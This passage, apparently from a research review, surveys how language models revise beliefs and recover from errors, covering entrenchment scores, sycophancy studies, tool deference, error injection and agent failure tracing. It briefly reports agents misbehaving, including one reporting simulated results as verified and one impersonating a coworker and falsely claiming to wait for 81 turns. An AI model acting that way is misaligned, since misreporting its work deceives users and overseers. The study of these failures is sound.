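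He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to measure belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believed, whatever the evidence. For each question they take the belief at the start of the reasoning, b, and the change by the end, Δb. They then fit the line Δb = β₀ + β₁b across many questions. The score M is the estimated slope:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

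If the martingale property holds, the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means higher starting beliefs tend to go with more upward updates. Here is an invented case with four questions.

| First belief | Final belief | Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The mean first belief is 0.5 and the mean update is zero. The numerator of M is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07, and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M = 0.35. A first belief 0.1 higher predicts an update 0.035 higher.

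He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no system prompt, a prompt to question its first view, or a prompt to argue only for that view.

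With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These values are for a single reasoning step, so they can add up over a trace and are not comparable with the 0.35 in the invented case. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained for extended reasoning, showed the least entrenchment. In forecasting debates, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

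The three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning cast doubt on the measure. All three came from paper decisions in which the prompt told models to argue only for the first view, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment. The same prompt did raise the slope in forecasting, so the measure seems to work better there.

He and colleagues found a link between slope and accuracy in forecasting. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Step-by-step setups with a slope near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a slope around 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across setups that persists after adjusting for model and prompt, although He and colleagues describe it as causal. They could not show the link for paper acceptance decisions,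 possibly because those decisions are themselves noisy.

### Is a positive slope irrational?

A positive slope can also appear when a model first states a cautious belief and then justifiably becomes more confident. Suppose each row of the invented case represents many questions. The slope is 0.35 however often the events came true, but whether reasoning helped depends on those frequencies. If the events came true 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of the time, the final beliefs were exactly right, the first ones were too close to 50%, and reasoning improved the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.159. If they came true 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the first beliefs were right and reasoning worsened the score from 0.200 to 0.206.

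A perfect Bayesian would never be timid in this way, because it would already have drawn every conclusion its information supports. Models need many tokens to work out what follows from a question, so we would hope to see their beliefs sharpen somewhat as they reason. A positive slope therefore shows that the first and final beliefs are inconsistent, but an auditor needs known outcomes to tell which is miscalibrated.

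Noise has the opposite effect. It lowers the slope, because an error that makes the first belief look too high also makes the update look too low by the same amount. In the invented case, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce the slope from 0.35 to about 0.125 in a large sample. With the same errors, a model that followed the Bayesian rule perfectly would appear to have a slope of about −0.17. The published values could therefore understate entrenchment, and a model with a score near zero could still be entrenched.

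It is also unclear whose beliefs the study measured. GPT-4o read each trace and gave a probability after every step, and the printed prompt asked for its own assessment as an independent observer. Some of the measured updates may therefore reflect GPT-4o growing more convinced as it read a one-sided argument. Other judge models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78, and two human evaluators reached 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement shows that readers respond to the text in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the model's own answer changed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead defines the martingale property on the model's own sequence of answers. Forcing the model to answer at the start and end of each trace would also avoid relying on a judge.

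### When evidence arrives in stages

The study by He and colleagues involved reasoning without new external evidence. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the model has to name the group behind a cyberattack. The model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and gives an answer after each turn. It can see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

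Eight models attempted 50 cases each. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and it did not change for the other six models. Changing answers more often did not by itself improve accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never found the right group.

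Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form first. This persistence is a problem, since about four-fifths of the runs ended on a wrong answer, but it may have other causes. The evidence begins with the group's profile and motives, so the first turn may be unusually informative, and a model that has never learned about the right group can't switch to it. Presenting the same evidence in reverse order would help test the anchoring explanation. The models ran with extended reasoning off or set to a minimum, so the result may not hold for reasoning models at full effort. Each case also ran only once.

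### Results from tools

Agents get much of their evidence from tools, and their main fault seems to be deferring to it too much. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, gave three open models Python and a Wikipedia search to answer multiple-choice questions, and measured the probability of the right answer before and after each tool result. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this probability rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. But when it was already 0.8 or more, it fell by 15.5 points, and 15.9% of these updates turned a right answer into a wrong one.

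Some decline is expected, because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues kept the starting beliefs and shuffled the updates among the questions. In the high-confidence group, the right answer's probability dropped from above one half to below it in 16.3% of the real updates, compared with 5.5% of the shuffled ones and 10.3% of those shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. So the updates did more harm than chance would produce, though chance may explain part of the 16.3%.

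A model can abandon a correct answer even when the tool it uses returns a correct result. In one example, a model had to find the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. It was almost certain of the correct option, which listed both 98,770 and an equivalent formula as right. After a Python calculation confirmed that the two were equal, the model switched to an option that gave only the number.

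Zhao and colleagues express minimal change as a formula. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The revised log-odds are (1 − λ) times the model's own plus λ times the tool's, where λ is the authority the model gives the tool. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the tool gives it 0.6, and λ = 0.5, the revised probability is 0.79. Because the formula takes an average, a less confident tool result always lowers the model's confidence. A Bayesian who treated the tool result as independent evidence, favouring the right answer by three to two, would instead raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.93. Which calculation is appropriate depends on whether the tool adds evidence or only offers a second opinion on the same evidence.

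In 3,514 tool-assisted traces that ended in a wrong answer, GPT-5 labelled the tool evidence as contradicting the answer or irrelevant to it. In 3,452 of these (98.2%), the answering model still gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. The figure covers only traces that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often models ignore contrary evidence. The study also measured these probabilities after the model had settled on an answer, when high probabilities are common. Three experts read a separate sample of 240 wrong traces and judged the model highly confident in 57.8% of those with contradictory evidence and 41.1% of those with irrelevant evidence. High confidence in a final answer is therefore weak evidence that the tool results supported it, even if the 98% figure overstates the problem.

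In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took cases in which a model using tools had abandoned a right answer, and condensed the misleading part of the trace into a short false clue. They then showed the models the same clue with different descriptions.

| How the prompt described the clue | Right answers lost, average of three models |
| --- | --- |
| Something the model's earlier reasoning may have overlooked | 69.2% |
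| A report from an external tool | 49.8% |
| Additional reference information | 44.1% |
| A tool report, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 19.1% |

The cases were selected because they easily misled models, so these rates are not typical. The differences between the rates still matter, because only the presentation of the evidence changed.

### Yielding to pressure

A model may also agree with a user who pushes for an answer without offering evidence, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. This is the opposite of entrenchment, but one system can have both faults. For example, it may ignore a document that contradicts its answer, then change the answer when a customer objects.

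Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight current models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, the user pushed a particular answer or opinion three times. The table shows how often the model had adopted it by the end, excluding conversations in which the model already agreed at the start.

| What the user pushed | Adopted |
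| --- | --- |
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The last row may not be an error, since a personal choice has no right answer. On the harder puzzles, most concessions came from models that couldn't solve the problem. Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could rarely solve, compared with 3.5% of those about puzzles they solved reliably. A single sycophancy rate combines two different mistakes: following a confident user when unsure of the answer, and dropping an answer the model can work out.

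When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or equation. This result excludes replies to 14 items, mostly the largest problems, on which Claude exceeded its token limit. The rate at which Claude adopted wrong answers on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero overall, but by only 7.8 points in conversations observed under both reasoning settings. Reasoning may help less outside puzzles. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found no consistent link between reasoning and how often three models swapped a right answer for the user's wrong one. With reasoning on, all three were more likely to go from unsure to wrong.

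The form of the pressure made little difference in Yang and colleagues' tests. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, logical fallacies in 12.9% and emotional appeals in 13.2%. Other studies found larger differences. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. A plausible argument seems to be even more effective. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested wrong suggestions on probability problems and found that performance fell by 34% relative to normal when the suggestion came with a mistaken solution written by another model, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of justification. Because a mistaken solution looks like evidence, a model that considers it is not simply giving in, but it should still find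 the error.

Pressure can also help, because a model that reconsiders may correct a wrong answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

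When challenged, a model corrects some share c of its wrong answers and abandons some share k of its right ones. The challenge raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below c / (c + k). For OLMo-2 7B on one set of science questions, c was 36.8% and k was 12.8%, so the break-even accuracy was 74.2%. The model started at 76.6% and fell 1.2 points, though with 500 questions the drop could be due to chance. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's test of forced reconsideration, the two rates were about equal, so the break-even accuracy was about 50%.

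Making a model less likely to abandon right answers can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activations towards keeping its answer, in a test that did not allow it to reason. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. An evaluation that counted only abandoned right answers would have shown the improvement but missed the drop in corrections.

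## How well do models recover from their own errors?

Recovering from an error means correcting both the answer and any effects the error has already had. Suppose the agent in the delivery case saves "delivered on time" to memory and releases the full 50,000 euros before it finds the clause on receipt. It then reports the correct penalty of 1,000 euros, but the note in memory is still wrong, and the supplier still has the 1,000 euros the buyer could have withheld.

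An auditor can check three levels of recovery separately.

| Level | What it requires | In the delivery case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer recovery | The final answer is right | The agent reports 1,000 euros |
| Withdrawal | The system gives up the false claim and everything it built on it | "On time", the zero penalty and the saved note all go |
| Outside repair | Someone reverses or makes up for effects outside the system | The buyer recovers the 1,000 euros |

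A system can also withdraw a claim and still get the answer wrong, for example by dropping "on time" and then miscalculating the penalty. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that accepting a correction to one step does not show that the outcome has recovered.

### Inserting an error on purpose

A model's own mistakes are awkward to study because someone has to find each one in a long trace. Many researchers therefore use error injection. They take a trace that led to a right answer, alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. Because they know what the error is and where it is, they can see how the model responds to it.

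In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran this test mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a small model without special reasoning training. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). In the maths problems, they changed a number or an operator. In the other tasks, they added a misleading step, such as a confident wrong claim or a reversed conclusion. They made these changes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each trace, which gave 21,238 continuations.

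Each continuation falls into one of three classes. Suppose the inserted step is "2% of 50,000 is 100". If the model arrives at a penalty of 1,000 euros without mentioning the error, that is silent bypass. If it writes "wait, 2% is 1,000", that is explicit correction. If it answers 100 euros, the error has propagated.

Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a keyword rule, then used a language model to judge the cases the rule handled badly. All figures below are percentages.

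| Continuations | Accuracy without the error | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, keyword rule | | 38.7 | 18.3 | 43.0 |
| All, after judging | | 45.3 | 26.9 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K, after judging | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU, after judging | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BBH, after judging | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The rule treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of correction even when they came from the inserted text. It also missed maths answers in which the model went straight to the right number without comment. On GSM8K, the measured bypass rate was 41% with the rule and 94.5% with the judge.

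The split between bypass and correction is still unreliable. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions, and depending on the version, bypass made up between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that did not propagate the error. Two people also labelled 500 continuations. They agreed on every case of propagation, but they labelled many of the judge's "corrections" as bypasses. The instructions that best matched their labels imply that bypass makes up about 64% of all continuations and explicit correction no more than about 8%. The table's figure of 26.9% for explicit correction is therefore probably much too high.

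Propagation rises as tasks get harder for the model. Within MMLU, where the format stays the same, it ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. The human labels show the same order across the three sets but a smaller spread, with 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH in a random sample. The human and software rates differed on BBH because the software had marked some right answers as wrong.

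In Jia and Mu's regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of inserted error for 0.8%. The type can still matter within a particular task. On multi-step arithmetic, a changed number propagated in 64.5% of continuations, while misleading text propagated in 18.6%. An auditor testing a contracts assistant should therefore insert errors that would mislead it, such as a wrong date or definition.

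### Right answers, wrong traces

Silent bypass gives the user the right answer but makes the trace harder to audit. The trace contains a false claim that the model did not use, and nothing in the text distinguishes it from the claims the model did use. An auditor who flags the false step will therefore wrongly suspect the answer. Finding no false steps is also of little help if the model would have given the same answer regardless of what the trace contained. When an agent saves its trace or a summary of it, the false claim may become a premise in a later task.

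In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found an extreme form of error recovery in reasoning models. They inserted an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning and compared the reasoning's conclusion with the model's final answer. In one printed example of silent revision, the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model ends at 20 dollars, but the model then gives the correct answer, 18 dollars.

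Three DeepSeek-R1 models silently recovered from the error in 55% to 78% of runs on altered GSM8K problems, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B corrected the error explicitly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%. On a harder set, those figures were 81.9% and 10.8%. Models that recover about equally often can therefore differ greatly in how much of the recovery an auditor can see in their reasoning traces.

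Phan and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the effect. It persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not just memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again. The researchers conclude that the models detect the error internally without putting it into words.

The effect almost disappears when the errors are the models' own. On unaltered problems, at most 1.9% of runs had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. Among only the runs whose reasoning had gone wrong, between 0% and about 11% still reached the right answer, depending on the model and the problem set. One likely reason is that researchers can insert an error into any problem, including the many that a model finds easy, while a model's own errors are concentrated in the problems it finds hard. Error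 injection is a good test of how a model handles a wrong tool result or a faulty message from another agent, but it probably overstates how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

### From unreliable self-correction to partial recovery

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023–24 that models asked to review their answers without outside help often changed correct ones to incorrect ones. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could fix an error when told where it was, but struggled to find the first wrong step themselves.

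Models trained to reason are much better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reran Tyen and colleagues' five-task test. Depending on the task, GPT-4 located the first error in 17.1% to 62.3% of traces, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located it in 64.3% to 92.0%.

Researchers altered the reasoning traces of nine open models in seven ways, from a harmless rewording to an invented mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations from each altered trace. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. When a different model continued the altered trace, recovery depended on which model took over. QwQ-32B recovered in about 98% of cases, whichever model had written the trace, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered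 in about 67%.

Recovery made the traces longer. After a wrong step, they grew by 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models and by 390% for the ninth. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common just after an alteration. Accuracy fell most consistently after a change that introduced no error. Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the trace to remove most of its expressions of doubt while keeping its content. The models continued in the more confident style and corrected themselves less. Training a model to sound more decisive may therefore weaken its ability to recover.

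All nine models had already solved every problem, so these results show recovery from interference on tasks within a model's ability. Models recover less well in studies of failed traces. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) takes failed Qwen3-4B traces on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cuts each trace at ten evenly spaced points, and samples 16 continuations from each point. In the traces it prints, the success rate is high from the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. After the drop, more reasoning rarely helped, and going back to an earlier point in the trace worked better.

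Models without reasoning training still recover poorly from their own errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four such models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. Externally inserted expressions of uncertainty did steer them away from wrong paths, which suggests that their main difficulty was noticing that something had gone wrong.

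### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

A model can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this in 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, using 400 rebus puzzles. These puzzles encode a word or phrase in a picture, and solving one often requires reinterpreting a clue. At each stage of a trace, they scored the model's candidate answer, the evidence it had used and how well the two fitted together, each from 0 to 1. They took the average as the quality of the current interpretation.

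The models often found a better interpretation but did not adopt it. The share they failed to adopt ranged from 7.7% for GPT-5.5 to 60.2% for Doubao 2.1 Pro. When a model explicitly noted a conflict between its candidate interpretation and the evidence, it failed to revise effectively in 32.7% to 66.9% of traces.

The differences between models are hard to interpret. The recorded reasoning averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and more than 19,000 for Kimi K3, so GPT-5.5 may have abandoned interpretations that were not recorded. Doubao 2.1 Pro scored 41.2% overall but 86.4% on the puzzles where both its first and final answers were available, so many of its runs probably ended without an answer. Some of its abandoned interpretations may come from those runs.

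On puzzles where both a first and a final answer were available, unaided revision raised every model's accuracy by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The models corrected only 3.1% to 22.8% of their wrong first answers and made at most 11.1% of the right ones wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning hindered two Qwen models. They stopped each model after it had noted a conflict while holding a wrong candidate. The researchers then either kept its reasoning so far or deleted it, leaving only the picture, the task and a standard note of the conflict.

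| Model | Wrong candidates tested | Kept the wrong answer, with and without earlier reasoning | Reached the right answer, with and without earlier reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 60 | 56.7%, 25.0% | 10.0%, 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 44 | 47.7%, 9.1% | 11.4%, 15.9% |

Deleting the reasoning made both models much more likely to drop a wrong answer but only slightly more likely to find the right one. It also led to more errors in comparison cases where the candidate answer had been right. Clearing a model's context is therefore a poor general remedy, because it removes sound conclusions along with faulty ones.

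### Early misreadings in long conversations

Conversations raise the same problem, because a model's earlier replies stay in the text it reads. Laban and colleagues gave models either a complete request or the same request in pieces over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that performance fell by about 30% when the request came in pieces, which Laban and colleagues attributed to models making an assumption early and then holding on to it.

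*Intent Mismatch* disputes part of this diagnosis. Tentative assumptions are often reasonable, and the simulated users in the experiment never objected when the model guessed wrong, though many real users would have. Rewriting the users' messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the loss. Both accounts may be right, since a user's correction only helps if the model can abandon its first interpretation.

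Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly. They gave 18 models a video and a set of true clues that together identified one object or moment. The models averaged 50.0% accuracy when they received all the clues in one list and 39.3% when they received one clue per turn. Every model lost accuracy, though o3 lost only 3.9 points.

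In six of the models, deleting the earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Planting a wrong guess among those replies lowered it by 2.2 to 28.9 points, even though the video and all the clues were still available. Deleting the replies did not recover all the accuracy lost when the clues were split across turns, so the splitting itself must also do some harm.

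Models also have trouble tracking which instructions still apply after someone proposes a change. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), accuracy across eight models fell by 5.55 points when the user accepted a proposed change to the task and by 8.06 points when the user rejected it, even though a rejected proposal should change nothing. The losses were about the same when the whole exchange appeared in a single message, so conversation length does not explain them. The weakness is not universal, since GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition.

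*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes repairing a failed conversation by finding the earlier exchange that the model misread and correcting the misreading there. In the delivery case, that would mean returning to the turn where the model first took "delivery" to mean "dispatch", because correcting only the final figure leaves the misreading in the conversation.

### How a false claim spreads through an agent's run

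An agent can use a false claim as well as repeat it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced how this happened in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, they looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, then followed that error forward.

The errors usually began early, and most were bad decisions or invented facts. In the larger of the two collections Yu and colleagues used, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Typically, an agent wrote a false belief into a plan or list of facts and sent it to another agent, and one of the two then acted on it. In 74 runs, the system kept the false information and reused it. Reuse matters more to an auditor than storage, because a false note that no agent reads again does no harm, so Yu and colleagues do not count storage alone as propagation.

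In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents received this evidence but did not use it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false information. Usually the system changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. This is weak evidence about recovery in general, because the study covers only failed runs and the errors that led to them. An agent that removed its error and succeeded could not appear in it. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues do not report having human annotators check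 its records. The starting point it chose was within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

Wang and colleagues also judged whether restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. They thought it would have been in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

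### Effects outside the system

Returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo its changes to its environment. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Rewinding the agent's memory would leave the account with the wrong name.

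Restarting an agent from an earlier point can make matters worse, because the agent may repeat an action that has already gone through, such as a payment. Conventional software prevents this by giving each request a key and refusing duplicates. But an agent writes its request from scratch each time, so the second may differ from the first and get past the check.

Failed attempts can also change shared memory, and a retry would start with those changes in place. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing agents, therefore blocks automatic retries of attempts that update shared memory.

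There is little evidence on how often agents repair the effects of their errors on outside systems. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system. For now, an auditor has to check the payment system, mailbox or database directly, because an agent's statement that it has corrected an error doesn't show that it has repaired those effects.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

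When a system fails, people can disagree about which step caused the failure, and a convincing diagnosis may be wrong. Investigators can test a diagnosis with counterfactual replay. They return the system to the moment before the suspected step, substitute a different action and let the same agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the diagnosis has some support.

An agent might also succeed on a second attempt by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each replay with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and continues from there. It runs five continuations of each kind. Its score, causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

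The test takes place in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Canale and Soulis collected 62 recurring failures by small models. They showed each complete run to 13 leading models, which had to choose one step and an action to replace it.

In a task about compensation for a late delivery, the agent had failed to send the customer a complete email. Most of the models replaced that email. With Grok 4.7's version, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, a repair of 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead replaced the step before the email, changing the amount of a refund. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so its diagnosis lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

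Across all 62 failures, causal repair ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures went unrepaired by every model. Replaying the original action from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a test without this placebo would count successes due to chance as repairs.

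In a second test, five models monitored runs in progress, without access to the outcome, and could replace one action just before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points for diagnosing failures afterwards but 30.6 for intervening live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. Three other models took both tests and showed no reliable gap, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

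Replay finds a step where a different action would have helped, which may not be where the error began. In the delivery case, blocking the payment would prevent the loss, even though the misreading of "delivery" came much earlier. Replay also requires restoring the environment exactly. That is possible in a simulation, but a company investigating a real payment would have to rebuild the situation in a test copy of its systems.

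### Auditing a belief before acting on it

A belief is easier to correct before an agent acts on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for doing this, called SAVER. The model first writes four candidate lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or starting from assumptions. SAVER then selects two that differ in structure. An auditor, which is also a language model, searches them for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences. For each fault, the auditor identifies the step, gives its evidence and states what would count as a repair.

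SAVER then edits only the faulty steps. It looks for a revision r of the original reasoning r₀ that minimises L(r) + λΔ(r, r₀), where L counts the repair conditions r still fails, Δ measures how far r departs from r₀, and λ sets how much weight to give to keeping changes small. This resembles minimal change in AGM. In the delivery case, the auditor would flag "delivery means dispatch" as an unsupported assumption, and the repair would replace it with the contract's definition and leave the price and the 2% rate unchanged. Since one repair can expose another fault, such as an "on time" that no longer follows, SAVER repeats the audit for up to ten rounds.

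Yuan and colleagues tested the procedure on small models answering questions that draw on several documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one such set, HotpotQA.

| Method | Exactly right answers | Reasoning with no detected fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 24.9% |
| SAVER without the repair stage | 44.0% | 33.7% |
| Full SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% |

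The repair stage made a large difference to the reasoning, which scoring only the answers would not have shown. It made almost no difference to the answers, so the gain in accuracy over ordinary reasoning must come from other parts of the procedure, probably from writing and comparing several candidates.

Yuan and colleagues call the repaired reasoning more "faithful", but they mean that the available evidence supports each step, which is closer to validity. They also measured faults with the same audit procedure that guides the repairs, so part of the improvement may just be reasoning that passes this particular audit. Independent human checks of the repaired steps would show how much of the improvement is real.

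SAVER left faults in 18.6% of its final reasoning on HotpotQA and in 30.6% on MuSiQue, a harder set. It lowers the score of a candidate that still has faults, but it acts on the best one available even if it has faults. For an irreversible step such as a payment, a company would do better to have the agent stop and ask a person. The repeated audits also take more computation than a single pass, and Yuan and colleagues note that SAVER cannot yet adjust how deeply it checks to how difficult the task is.

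## What should a record of revisions contain?

Correcting the effects of an error requires knowing what relied on the faulty claim. In the delivery case, a saved transcript would contain "on time", a penalty of zero, the clause on receipt and a penalty of 1,000 euros, in that order. A careful reader could work out that the clause overturned the first conclusion. But software searching the transcript a month later would find two penalties, neither marked as current, and no list of the notes and payments that relied on the first one.

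*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) distinguishes records by their purpose. A transcript preserves what happened, and a provenance log records how the system produced an output. Neither necessarily shows which claims are still current, what replaced the others, or what depends on each claim.

### Storing a reason for every belief

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In his 1978 MIT master's thesis, published in 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that keeps track of a problem-solving program's beliefs. The module tracks whether a belief has support, not whether it is true, and Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name.

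*Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) surveys the main designs. The program gives the module fixed rules and a set of premises, which can change. The module applies the rules and labels statements as true, false or unknown. When it derives a statement, it can store the rule and the other statements it used as a justification. Following the justifications back from a conclusion produces a tree that ends in premises. Justifications can't be circular, so a belief can't support itself.

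For the first conclusion in the delivery case, the module might store the following.

| Statement | Justification |
| --- | --- |
| D: "delivery" means dispatch | premise |
| S: the supplier dispatched the goods on 28 March | premise |
| U: the goods were due on 31 March | premise |
| T: the delivery was on time | D, S and U |
| Z: the penalty is zero | T |
| F: the buyer owes the full 50,000 euros | Z |

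If the program withdraws D, then T, Z and F lose their justification. The dates in S and U keep their labels. The module determines this by following stored links, without rereading the contract. It can also trace a contradiction back to the premises behind it, which gives the program a short list of premises that may be wrong.

A conclusion may have more than one justification. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version stores, for each statement, every minimal set of premises that is enough to derive it. Suppose the buyer had also agreed to extend the deadline to 5 April. "On time" would then have a second set, the extension and the receipt on 3 April, and would still hold if D were withdrawn. When Park and colleagues withdrew one reason for an answer that still had another, models often failed. The drawback of storing every set is that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the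 size of the problem.

### Why a language model does not supply the links

When a premise is withdrawn, a truth maintenance system removes it and recomputes what follows from the rest, but a language model still has the premise in its text. To find out what models' answers depended on after a withdrawal, Park and colleagues blocked the last token of the input from drawing directly on earlier passages. In the priority task, when the answer should have stayed the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the model's first answer raised it by 0.9. The other three tasks showed no consistent pattern, so this method would be an unreliable way to reconstruct links missing from a record.

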